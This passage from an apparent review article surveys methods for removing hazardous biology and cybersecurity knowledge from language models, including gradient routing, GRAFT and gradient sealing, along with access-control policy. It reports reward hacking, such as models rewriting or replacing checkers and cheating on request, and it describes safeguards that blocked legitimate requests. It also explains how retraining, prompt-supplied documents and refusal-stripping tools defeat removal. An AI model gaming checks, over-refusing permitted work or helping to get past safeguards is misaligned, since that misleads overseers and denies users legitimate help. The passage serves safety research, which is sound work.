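The middle columns help to separate the effect of deletion from that of the cleanup. Fine-tuning brought the RMU-only models back almost to the originals' biology scores. It raised the REX version of Qwen3.5, without its experts attached, from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost exactly its score of 62.9% after deletion but before the cleanup. Intern-S2 returned to 64.6%, compared with 64.3% before the cleanup. In these two cases, ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the deletion. Gemma and the three cybersecurity models kept part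 of the cleanup's effect.

The cleanup therefore accounts for most of REX's low initial scores, while the deletion accounts for more of the reduction that remains after fine-tuning. This distinction matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can fine-tune with the experts attached, but someone who downloads the public version does not have them. Their fine-tuning would be closer to the third column of results. The team did not fine-tune the released version a second time or try to restore the knowledge with hazardous text. REX has not been tested against the kind of attack that O'Brien and colleagues used on their filtered models.

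### Removing first, then redirecting

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) had earlier used a different order of steps in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*. They worked with image classifiers that had already been trained on some corrupted examples, such as pictures with wrong labels, when the developer had found only some of those examples. REM adds new neurons to the network, then applies an unlearning method to the original weights using only the known corrupted examples. The unlearning step also reduces the network's general accuracy.

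To repair the network, REM trains it, with the new neurons added, on all the data, including the corrupted examples that nobody has found. Each ordinary example activates its own random selection of the new neurons, while all the known corrupted examples share one selection. Training directs the corruption into these shared neurons, and the unlearning method continues to keep it out of the original weights. The developer then discards all the new neurons.

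Schoepf and colleagues explain the order much as in the two-neuron example. A trained network keeps using neurons that already contain the information, because that is easier than relearning it in new ones. The old neurons have to lose the information before training can redirect it. REX only weakens the experts it copies and leaves the main unlearning step until the end, which may be one reason so much biology remained after deletion.

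In one test, the corrupted images carried a visual mark that made the network assign them to the wrong class, and the developer knew about half of them. The original weights gave that class 99% of the time before REM and about 10% afterwards, which is chance with ten classes. The enlarged network still gave it. Across three kinds of corruption and a range of discovery rates, REM classified about 81% of the corrupted images correctly on average. A network retrained without the known corrupted examples classified 54% correctly, because it learned from the ones the developer had missed.

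REM was tested on small networks learning to recognise objects and house numbers, with 1,000 corrupted examples. Correcting a wrong label also differs from removing true knowledge, because the clean images teach the network the right answer. The results show that redirection after training is possible, but they are little evidence of whether a language model could lose virology this way and keep the rest of biology.

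### GRAFT: routing behaviour learned after pretraining

Routing should be easier when the unwanted material is new to the model. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way the developer did not intend. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes a test might rewrite the test. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning), takes an idea that Cloud and colleagues had tried in a small gridworld and extends it to language models.

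GRAFT freezes the finished model and adds two small groups of MLP neurons to every layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Both are on while the model attempts its tasks. A monitor flags some of the attempts that contain reward hacking. Flagged attempts update only the forget adapter, and all others update both. The model also does some training with only the retain adapter on, ideally on tasks that don't permit hacking, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

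While both of GRAFT's adapters are on, the monitor never changes the reward. In one test task, a model gets 1.0 for answering that a banana is yellow, and an unintended bonus of 0.1 for adding a word such as "actually" or "indeed". The monitor flags "actually" but misses "indeed". If the developer penalises flagged answers, "a banana is indeed yellow" earns the highest reward, and the model learns to say it. With both adapters on, the two words earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the one that the monitor misses. In this task and five other simple ones, the team did penalise flagged answers while training the retain adapter alone, which it did for only a fifth of the attempts.

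GRAFT also doubles the forget adapter's gradient on flagged attempts, because only one of the two equal-sized adapters learns from them. Without the doubling, the model would learn detected hacks more slowly than undetected ones, and the monitor would in effect be part of the reward.

#### Results from 135 million to 32 billion parameters

The largest reinforcement-learning test used Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles in which the model returned both a solution and the program that checked it. The monitor caught only attempts that replaced the checker with one that always passed. Penalizing flagged attempts stopped this, but the model still removed a rule from the checker in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, the complete model hacked in up to 38% of attempts, and deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 1.6%, below its starting rate of 4.7%. The model also solved about 16 percentage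 points more puzzles than before training. When the team updated both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts.

In the six simple tasks, which used a 135-million-parameter model, penalties and filtering suppressed the detected hacks but left high rates of undetected ones. GRAFT had the lowest overall rate of hacking but often performed worse on the intended task. It also failed in some cases. When the researchers swapped which hacks the monitor could detect in an addition task, the final model hacked about 60% of the time. In a sorting task, the model came to hack on every attempt, so it never produced a correct answer that training could reinforce.

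The test on Qwen3-32B used supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned from a fixed set of coding attempts by more capable models. Half of the attempts contained reward hacking, and the team labelled a random fifth of those. After training, the team gave each model 99 new tasks and told it to cheat. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the model before fine-tuning and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated about 30% of the time. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods had low cheating rates and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The team trained each model only once.

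The score of zero is stronger evidence about the model's behaviour than about its ability. The base model could cheat on request before this training, and its weights were frozen, so it kept whatever made cheating possible. The retain adapter must have changed whether the model used that ability. A developer may be satisfied with a model that refuses to cheat when told to, but if a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen and still knows how, the knowledge has not been removed.

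#### What GRAFT adds about absorption and adapters

GRAFT reduced hacks that the monitor had never flagged, as expected if absorption occurred. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. A model that already earns its reward through detected hacks is under less pressure to discover others, and a forget adapter that already makes a hack probably leaves less error for the retain adapter to learn from. In informal tests on the small tasks, they did not see the clear separation of gradient sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

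In GRAFT, LoRA adapters also separated the behaviour less well than added neurons did. Two LoRA adapters on the same table of weights are added together, so if each were a full table, every unflagged example would change both in exactly the same way. Some of this duplication probably remains in the narrower tables that LoRA uses. In GRAM, replacing the modules with LoRA adapters made little difference, possibly because GRAM's modules do not learn from general text, whereas both of GRAFT's adapters learn from every unflagged attempt.

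### Keeping knowledge modules separate through post-training

After pretraining, a language model goes through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning before it is deployed. Roland and colleagues tested GRAM only as a pretrained model and have not verified that its results hold in production. Post-training could weaken the separation between the core and the modules. If a developer trains the complete model to answer questions about viruses and those examples update the core, the core may learn what pretraining had kept in the virology module. Freezing the core would prevent this, but it would also keep the core from learning to follow instructions.

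GRAFT shows that a developer can use routing during post-training and still end up with a separable component. But its base model never changes and its adapters are new, so it does not test the harder case, in which a GRAM module would have to stay separate while the core around it is learning.

REX comes closer, since its added experts held knowledge from pretraining and fine-tuning could change the whole model. Deleting the experts after fine-tuning still lowered WMDP scores by 11 to 39 points. But Intern-S2's biology score without the experts rose from 29.6% to 55.0% during fine-tuning, even though the team had removed the life-science material from the data. Some of that rise probably came from the effect of the cleanup fading, which would not happen in a GRAM model. A fairer test for GRAM would give its core the same instruction training as a filtered model, with some virology questions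 in the data, and compare the two after deleting the module.

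## What a model can still do after a module is deleted

Even if a module stayed separate through post-training, deleting it would leave a core that retains a good deal of general science. Other people can train that core further or give it documents, and a capable core might infer some of the missing knowledge without such help.

### Overlap with neighbouring subjects

*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example to show why related knowledge is hard to separate. A model has learned six features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped animal that gallops is a zebra. The developer can remove the rule for tigers, but removing "big" and "striped" would also damage the model's knowledge of zebras. Virology similarly depends on general biology, so a model that can explain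 how cells make proteins already has part of the knowledge needed to explain how a virus reproduces.

Roland and colleagues call such capabilities entangled, and warn that separating them cleanly may be impossible when they overlap heavily. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing might reduce the loss of useful knowledge.

The evidence for this claim is mixed. GRAM removed subjects better than filtering only when half the labels were missing. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, SGTM gave a better trade-off than either filter, but the finished model was much worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment than the model trained without biology articles. Labelled biology articles did not train the core in either case, so their absence cannot explain most of the difference. SGTM's lower efficiency on all text explains some of it. Absorption may explain more, because the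 module was on for most medical articles and could have learned medical knowledge that was lost when the module was deleted. Losing knowledge of pathogens this way would be useful, but losing knowledge of broken bones would be harmful.

More precise labels might reduce the problem. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that models trained without the medical parts of documents performed slightly worse in biology, the closest subject, with no change in other sciences or outside science. In the largest models, this filtering made learning medicine more than 7,000 times slower in effective compute, compared with about 30 times when whole documents were removed. Some of the apparent overlap between subjects may come from labelling whole documents, which mix harmless and hazardous passages. The 2024 version of gradient routing masked individual tokens, so routing could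 in principle use such labels. But better labels would not help with features like "striped", which both subjects need.

### Retraining the model

If documents on a subject are filtered out of a model's training data, someone with those documents and enough computing power could still train the model further until it knew the subject about as well as an unfiltered model. Deleting a module cannot protect better than never training on the subject, so how well a model resists retraining always depends on how much data and compute an attacker has.

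Recovering a removed capability may take little compute compared with pretraining. The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. Roland and colleagues say the budget for their own, much smaller attack "models a limited adversary". They say an attacker with substantially more data or compute should be able to recover part of the capability, even from filtered models.

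Finding data may be a greater obstacle, but not for every kind of knowledge. GRAM's virology papers came from a public repository, so an attacker could download similar papers to restore general knowledge of the field. Rare or scattered information would be harder to collect, so removing it could hinder an attacker most.

#### Gradient Sealing

The masks used in gradient routing cannot prevent retraining, because they are part of the developer's training program and an attacker can train without them. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to build a similar restriction into the released weights.

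Their method uses a property of the MLPs in models such as Llama and Qwen. Each hidden unit has a gate, which computes a weighted sum *u* of its inputs and passes it through the function *φ*(*u*) = *u*/(1 + *e*^(−*u*)). For one token, the gradient of the gate's weights is

gradient = *c* · *φ*′(*u*) · *h*

where *h* is the input to the MLP, *φ*′ is the slope of the function, and *c* combines the effects of the rest of the network. The slope is 0.5 when *u* is 0 and about −0.05 when *u* is −4. With *h* and *c* unchanged, pushing *u* from 0 down to −4 therefore shrinks the gradient to about a tenth of its size.

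The developer first trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden subject and records which gates' values rise most. The second stage starts again from the original weights. It trains the model to do badly on the forbidden sample and well on other text, with an added penalty on the selected gates:

seal loss = average of max(0, *u* − *τ*)²

When the threshold *τ* is −4, the penalty is 9 for a gate value of −1 and zero for any value of −4 or below.

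The most relevant test started with models that, like a filtered model, had never learned the forbidden facts. The team trained models on questions about 180 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then attacked these models by fine-tuning them on 200 questions and answers about 20 other authors. The developer prepared for the attack with either the same 200 questions or 200 different ones about the same 20 authors. The table shows extraction strength, a measure of how much of the answers can be extracted from a model, after five passes over the attack data. Lower values are better for the developer.

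| Model | No defence | Sealed using different questions | Sealed using the attacker's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 19.4% | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 26.4% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 45.1% |

Sealing with the attacker's own questions cut extraction by about half or more, but a developer will rarely know exactly what data an attacker will use. Sealing with different questions helped much less, and it did not help on two of the six models, including the largest.

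The second test measured whether hazardous knowledge could be restored after it was removed from a model that already had it. After fine-tuning on other documents from the same field, the sealed model scored 34.1% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 34.8% for the RMU model and 65.4% for the undefended model. RMU lost its effect quickly in Shilov and colleagues' relearning test, so this fine-tuning attack was probably too weak to show whether sealing lasts longer than RMU. It ran for 150 updates, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for up to 10,000, with the same batch size and a learning rate five times as high.

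Measurements inside the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model also suggest the seal is only partial. The average size of the slope in the selected gates fell by 23% on the attacker's questions and by 11% on ordinary questions. Only about 3.3% of gate values were at or below −4 before the attack, and ten passes of fine-tuning reduced that share to 0.6%.

The sealed model was also no slower to learn. Its extraction strength rose by 2.0 percentage points during the attack, compared with 0.9 for the undefended model, and its final value was lower only because it started lower. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not show slower learning.

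Sealed models could still learn a harmless subject, since three of them predicted economics text almost as well as undefended models after training on economics. The team then attacked only one of these models, and sealing kept its advantage there. But the team reports single runs for these analyses and tested only ordinary fine-tuning, not an attack designed to undo the seal. The method also assumes that the developer's sample and the attacker's data will affect the same gates. The results are early evidence that a developer can make some retraining harder, but they do not show that a developer can make a released model unable to learn a subject.

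### Information supplied by a user or a search tool

An attacker may be able to restore deleted knowledge through the prompt, without changing the weights. Suppose a developer has completely removed a model's knowledge of what a tiger is. A user can describe a tiger in the prompt as a big striped cat, perhaps under another name, and the model can then use that description to answer questions about it. Shumailov and colleagues call this "ununlearning". They argue that it works even on a model that never trained on the subject, so better removal cannot prevent it. They conclude that developers also need to filter what users put into a model and what it produces.

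The paper presents no experiments, and the strength of its argument depends on how much information the user has to supply. One sentence is enough to define a tiger because the model retains the other knowledge it needs. Someone asking for help with a complex laboratory procedure might have to provide much more, and might not know what is missing. A search tool makes this easier by finding relevant passages.

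O'Brien and colleagues tested part of the argument on their filtered models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, so they could find answers in the text despite lacking knowledge of the subject.

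This is good evidence that filtered models can read hazardous material, but weaker evidence that they can help someone act on it. Practical help may require noticing a missing step or explaining why an attempt failed, and a model without background knowledge might do these things badly. O'Brien and colleagues did not test such tasks, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability a model regains when it is given a document.

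Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have the same weakness, and they argue that removal should be one layer of defence among several. O'Brien and colleagues' experiment gives this some support, because adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering correctly even when they were given the abstracts. But when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defence they tested failed, including this combination.

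The layered approach is more convincing for models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can monitor prompts and search results. Shumailov and colleagues caution that monitoring will also have limits, because a request that looks harmless can be dangerous in context. With an open-weight model, the user controls the documents and can switch off any external filter. A released model without a virology module may therefore still be useful to someone who can find the right papers.

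### Working out the missing knowledge

A more capable model might need less help to recover deleted knowledge. In the discussion under the forum post by Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could keep learning and re-derive whatever they lacked. Someone replied that the same question applies to data filtering, and that both would still help. They argued that a model without virology knowledge would have to process a lot of text to reconstruct dangerous instructions, and that the developer of a closed model could detect this. They concluded that removing the knowledge would be at least as good as leaving it in.

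That is a reasonable case for removing the knowledge, but it doesn't show how much protection removing it would give. The benefit would be small if a future model could easily reconstruct the knowledge.

Most of the available experiments concern simple facts and unlearning applied after training. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that became much less certain that the company Oxford Properties owned Brookfield Place, a building complex in Toronto. The model remained more certain that Oxford Properties owned Brookfield Office Properties, and that Brookfield Office Properties owned Brookfield Place. Anyone can infer the first fact from these two.

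Even leaving documents out of training does not prevent such inferences, as the Wikipedia test by Ghosal and colleagues suggests.

Two studies from 2026 look for such connections systematically. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* maps the facts a model knows and how some imply others, to help check whether a target fact can be rebuilt. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* tests six patterns of logical inference, such as concluding that *p* implies *r* when *p* implies *q* and *q* implies *r*. A developer could use these methods to find supporting facts that also need removing. But many supporting facts have harmless uses, so removing them would bring back the problem of overlap.

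Ownership records are also much easier to reconstruct than laboratory techniques. A model can infer who owns a building from two sentences, but general principles may not determine which of many possible conditions will make an experiment work, so someone may have to run it to find out.

Deleted cybersecurity knowledge may be easier for a model to re-derive. A model without its cybersecurity module may still be able to program, and with the right tools it could examine software and test its guesses. None of these experiments tested whether a model could rebuild deleted knowledge this way.

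*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a more direct test. Researchers would remove a known result and the material that leads to it from a model, give the model basic principles and tools, and ask it to derive the result again. A proof checker or a hidden set of software tests would judge the answer. The test is meant to show whether models can make scientific discoveries, but it could also be used to test removal. After deleting a module, researchers could ask the core to reconstruct a harmless result that had appeared only in the module's training documents.

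With continual learning, a model updates its weights during use, so it could gradually relearn a deleted subject from the documents it handles. The developer could try to route those updates to a removable module as well, but would have to label new text as it arrived.

### What a convincing test would measure

The main experiments on SGTM and GRAM used loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Roland and colleagues note that loss strongly predicts performance on other tasks, but concede that it may be an incomplete measure. A convincing test would measure whether a model can help someone complete the steps of a dangerous task, using safe substitutes where the real task would be too hazardous. Open-ended questions would be a start. In the token-filtering study, the filtered models were about ten times less likely to answer medical questions correctly, which is a better indication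 of practical usefulness than loss.

The test would need to compare the model with a filtered model of the same size, to show whether deletion worked as well as never learning the subject. It would also need to compare people using the model with people using only a search engine, to show whether the model added anything to what they could already do. Larger models can be better at a subject even without its module, so researchers would also need to set a fixed level of dangerous ability in advance, instead of reporting only the fraction that deletion removed.

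Retraining attacks need to be tested with more than one amount of data and compute. Researchers could increase both until the model reached the dangerous level, and report the amounts used. They would also need to let the attacker tune the learning rate and try to undo the defence. Deeb and Roger's method of training on one set of facts and testing on another would help distinguish hidden knowledge from newly taught facts.

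Li, Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model also stays useful for ordinary tasks. This excludes attacks that raise the model's score on forbidden knowledge only by making it memorise the attack data at the expense of everything else. But an attacker interested in one dangerous task may not care if the model becomes worse at history or arithmetic, so a safety test should count any attack that leaves the model able to do that task.

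The model should also have the tools a real user would have, including search, documents and software for checking its work. Researchers would need to test these tools together with fine-tuning, since that combination defeated every defence in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. They would also need to read the model's intermediate reasoning, because *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that after RMU, models that reason step by step could give final answers that suggested the knowledge was gone while their written reasoning still pointed to the correct answers.

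Finally, the complete model has to be able to do the dangerous task before the developer deletes anything. Otherwise its failure afterwards isn't evidence that the deletion worked.

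## Deleting a module before release, or withholding it from some users

A developer with a modular model can delete a module before publishing the weights, so that nobody outside the company has it. It can instead keep the complete model on its own servers and switch on each module only for approved users. Roland and colleagues propose GRAM for both purposes.

### Jailbreaks, stolen weights and mistaken approvals

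A jailbreak can only extract knowledge that is in the model. If the developer deletes the virology module before release, no prompt can reach it, and training the model to stop refusing will not restore it. The core may still contain some virology knowledge, and an attacker can train it on more. A hosted model with the module turned off resists jailbreaks equally well, provided the company's software turns modules on or off based on the user's account, regardless of what the user types. Hosting also keeps the weights private, so users cannot retrain the core unless the company offers fine-tuning.

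Theft is a bigger problem for the hosted service, because someone who steals the complete model gets every module and can switch them all on. The developer could reduce this risk by keeping the modules on a few well-guarded machines and running only the core on the servers that handle public requests. Nobody needs to steal an open-weight release, since anyone can download it, but the developer probably keeps a complete copy that needs as much protection as before.

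With an open-weight release, the developer also doesn't approve users, so it cannot approve the wrong person. But the vaccine laboratory loses access too, unless the developer runs a hosted version. In a hosted service, an impostor who passes the checks gets a working virology module, although the cybersecurity module stays off. Roland and colleagues connect this selective access to least privilege, the security principle that people should have only the permissions their task requires. The developer can also cancel the impostor's account once it discovers the mistake, but it cannot recall published weights, even if someone later finds that the core retains too much dual-use knowledge.

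### Sixteen profiles, and a fivefold saving

Each of GRAM's four modules can be on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles. Filtering the pretraining data would need a separate run for each profile. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, a 2025 forum post by Cleo Nardo, lists 15 kinds of knowledge that a developer might want to control. Covering every combination of those by filtering would take 2¹⁵ = 32,768 runs.

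Roland and colleagues claim only a fivefold saving because they compared the methods on five profiles: no modules, and each of the four alone. These took five training runs with filtering and one with GRAM. They tried only one of the other 11 profiles, the one with all four modules on, so a claim of a sixteenfold saving would depend on ten combinations they had not tested.

The saving also depends on which profiles the developer wants. A developer who serves only the general public and virology laboratories would otherwise train two filtered models, so GRAM would halve the training cost. LoRA adapters would save about as much, because they also need only one main training run. A developer who would otherwise train one ordinary model and guard it with classifiers would save nothing on training.

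GRAM also saves memory. With four modules, the 800-million-parameter model has about 1 billion weights, while 16 filtered models would have 12.8 billion. Fifteen modules of the same size would bring the total to about 1.5 billion, slightly fewer than two filtered models would have.

### What serving a modular model requires

The company must first decide who may use which module. OpenAI already vets users of its restricted cybersecurity tools. Shivam (2026), in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Gradient routing limits what a user can reach after passing these checks, but it does not make the checks more accurate.

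In the simplest design, a user's account determines which modules are on, so the company doesn't have to sort requests by subject. A virologist would have the virology module on even when asking about train times, which should do little harm, since GRAM's general performance hardly changed with one module on. If a user without access asks about virology, the core might give a fluent but wrong answer, because it hasn't been trained to detect gaps in its knowledge. The company would probably need a classifier to detect such questions so that it could tell the user how to apply for access. The module would stay off even if the classifier missed a question.

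Servers also process requests from many users in batches, so that they read each weight from memory once for the whole batch. Suppose four of the 64 requests in a batch come from a virology laboratory. The server can run the core on all 64 and the virology module on only those four, because the module's output is added to the core's. But it must still load the whole module for just four requests.

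The server could instead run all four modules on every request and multiply the unwanted outputs by zero. At GRAM's proportions, this would use about 25% more weights per request than the core alone. The server could also hold virology requests until they fill a batch, but this would make users wait. Roland and colleagues note that many LoRA adapters can share one base model on a server, which is a similar problem, but they did not measure the speed of a GRAM model serving mixed batches.

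Servers save intermediate calculations for text they have already processed, such as long opening instructions, and reuse them for later requests. In GRAM, these calculations depend on which modules were on, because a module in one block changes the input to later attention heads. The server would therefore need to save separate calculations for each profile. Otherwise, an unapproved user's request could reuse calculations affected by the virology module.

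### The case for access control

Evžen Wybitul, who had worked on the 2024 gradient routing paper, proposed a broader scheme for access control in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), before GRAM existed. He gives the example of a user who asks which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, but so might someone who has split a harmful project into ordinary-looking questions. The company cannot tell from the text alone which of them is asking, and either could lie about their purpose. Wybitul concludes that the company needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check or proof that the user works at a particular institution.

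In his scheme, experts divide a field into categories of content, each with its own requirement for access. In his example for pathogen biology, anyone can see basic knowledge, but users must verify their identity to see protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, and need a biosafety certificate to see information about viral surface proteins. He says identity verification can cost less than $2 per user. The system checks each answer as the model writes it and stops the model if the user lacks the credentials for that category of content.

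Wybitul considers three ways to identify the category, including separate models for different users and classifiers. Separate models would be secure, but a company might need dozens of them. Classifiers are available now, but one fast enough for live use may be less capable than the model it monitors, which attackers could exploit.

Wybitul's third option uses gradient routing to build modules that the model itself switches on when a question requires their knowledge, whereas in GRAM the developer chooses which modules are on before the model starts to answer. If a question about viruses activated the virology module, an external program would detect this and check the user's credentials. Wybitul argues that an attacker who kept the module off to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge inside it.

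He calls this design entirely theoretical, and GRAM's results show how it could fail. Even with the virology module off, the core probably keeps some knowledge of biology, which an attacker could use without setting off the alarm.

Wybitul's argument is most convincing for requests that models already refuse. Verification lets legitimate researchers get answers, and other users lose nothing. Verification is harder to justify for questions that models now answer freely, because people who currently need no approval would have to apply for it. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. He thinks companies would accept this, since one published classifier system wrongly refuses about 0.5%. But his figure is an average over all queries, and the burden would fall mostly on people who work in or study biology.

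He acknowledges other drawbacks. The records would link people's real identities to sensitive questions, and they could be leaked or used for surveillance. Researchers in countries without the required certificates could be shut out. Some harmful projects may also consist entirely of steps that legitimate work needs, so no division into categories would separate the two.

Nardo's post makes a similar case for modules. A single model could give a pharmaceutical researcher chemistry and biology, a security analyst cybersecurity, and a schoolteacher basic science without its dangerous applications. Nardo also suggests partly turning down a module to study how a model uses its knowledge. For example, researchers could reduce a model's knowledge of safety tests and see whether its behaviour changes.

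These benefits are subject to Nardo's caveat that each module must be large enough to hold its subject. A company that hosts the model could still screen its answers for any knowledge that overflowed into the core, but a developer that releases the weights would release that knowledge to everyone.

A commenter doubted that routing would keep the knowledge contained, because they expected earlier layers to learn from gradients passing back through the module. They gave about a 63% chance that a routed network would still learn noticeably more of the unwanted behaviour than a filtered one. In later experiments, routing had an advantage mainly where labels were missing, so the post's title is too strong.

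### How companies restrict access in 2026

Companies already offer different capabilities to different users, mostly by putting different safeguards around the same model. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the same model. Fable is available to everyone, but when its safeguards detect certain cybersecurity or biology requests, a Claude Opus model answers instead. Mythos has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted organisations, through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for their November successors.

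Fable's safeguards restrict its answers on some subjects, but the knowledge is still in its weights, and anyone who gets past the safeguards can use it. To an ordinary user, Fable might still seem much like a model with a module switched off, since it does less on restricted subjects and works normally on everything else. The safeguards also block harmless work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, which suggests that many of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

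However, safeguards outside the model can make finer distinctions than a module can, and a company can change them without retraining the model. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but its safeguards still redirect requests to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of those vulnerabilities. A single cybersecurity module would include both skills unless the developer had labelled them separately before pretraining.

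GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes several layers of protection for it, including refusal training, classifiers and later reviews of suspicious use. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and other approved defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The version for other customers refuses such work, according to Fortune (2026). In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests about cybersecurity, so other layers would have to stop the rest.

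OpenAI also trains separate models for some approved users, including *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced in November. Results for an earlier model, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, help explain why. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of sensitive security requests with its usual safeguards, and 2.0% for Daybreak Blue users, for whom OpenAI had removed the external safeguards. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which had further training for security work, completed 95%.

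The refusals had remained part of GPT-5.6 Sol. A modular model would have the same problem, since switching on its cybersecurity module would restore knowledge without undoing its training to refuse. The developer would also have to train the model to answer when the module is on.

Restricted access also depends on everyone else who hosts the model. Crypto Valley Journal's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded Mythos-class model* (2026) mentions unauthorised access to Mythos systems through a third-party environment, but gives no details. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving cyber defenders better AI tools than attackers, says future schemes may need technical controls at both the companies that develop models and those that run them.

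### The argument over open-weight models

External safeguards are much weaker once the weights are public. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a reprinted Financial Times investigation, describes a free tool called Heretic. The reporters used it to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Its creator said people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. Tools of this kind only stop a model from refusing to share what it knows, so they would not work if the knowledge had been deleted.

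Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the reporters that removing dangerous material might make a model too naive to recognise a malicious purpose. Deleting a module could have the same effect. Without its virology module, a model might fail to see why a request was dangerous and help with the parts it still understood. A hosted service could leave that judgement to a separate classifier, but the developer of an open-weight model could not.

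In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), one such model, Kimi K3, had come close to the performance of the leading US models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and critics accused it of protecting its own business.

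Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement published on 27 July. He said the company had never advocated a ban, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he warned that developers cannot easily monitor open models or withdraw them after release. He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and cited the modular training research as one of several methods that may be promising. Anthropic corrected the statement the next day to say the research was a collaboration with AE Studio.

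Amodei's endorsement was cautious, since he wanted tests to determine whether the risks of open models could be reduced. He also rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he worried that someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence could take years.

AE Studio (2026) publicised the citation in a press release on 6 August. In it, Judd Rosenblatt, its chief executive, said that the released model "behaved as if it never learned that information", even when simulated attackers tried to train the knowledge back in. According to the press release, he had also argued in the Wall Street Journal that the strongest open models should be American and have dangerous capabilities removed before release.

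AE Studio has an interest in the method's success, and Rosenblatt is an author of the GRAM paper. He also claims more than the results support, since GRAM was slightly easier to retrain than the filtered models and the simulated attacks were small.

#### Who chooses the subjects

Someone has to decide which knowledge to withhold. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a commentary on restricted models, warns that an authoritarian-minded government might treat some true information as a threat. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that restricted releases could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. Modules could make these risks worse by making selective withholding easy. The training rule works on any subject with labels, whether virology or a political movement. Users of a hosted model might not know which modules were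 off unless the company told them.

Another objection is that restricting one model achieves little if others offer the same help. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says that within weeks of Anthropic restricting an early version of Mythos, two security firms achieved comparable results with older open-weight models. Where this is true, deleting a cybersecurity module would inconvenience the developer's users without stopping attackers. Deletion is more useful for knowledge that other models lack, but only until another developer releases a model that has it. Amodei similarly says that testing would have to be global and include China.

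Defenders may also need the withheld knowledge at short notice. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from security researchers that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use unrestricted open models. A hosted service could prepare for emergencies by approving likely responders in advance, but a public model with its cybersecurity module deleted would be of little help to them.

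Modules could make mandatory testing more practical. Tech Policy Press argues that safety reviews will have no force unless governments restrict the models that fail. If a modular model failed because of its knowledge of one subject, its developer could delete the module for that subject and submit the remaining core for another review, without a new training run. The reviewers would have to test whether the core was safe and whether it would stay safe if someone retrained it.

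### Why developers might not adopt it

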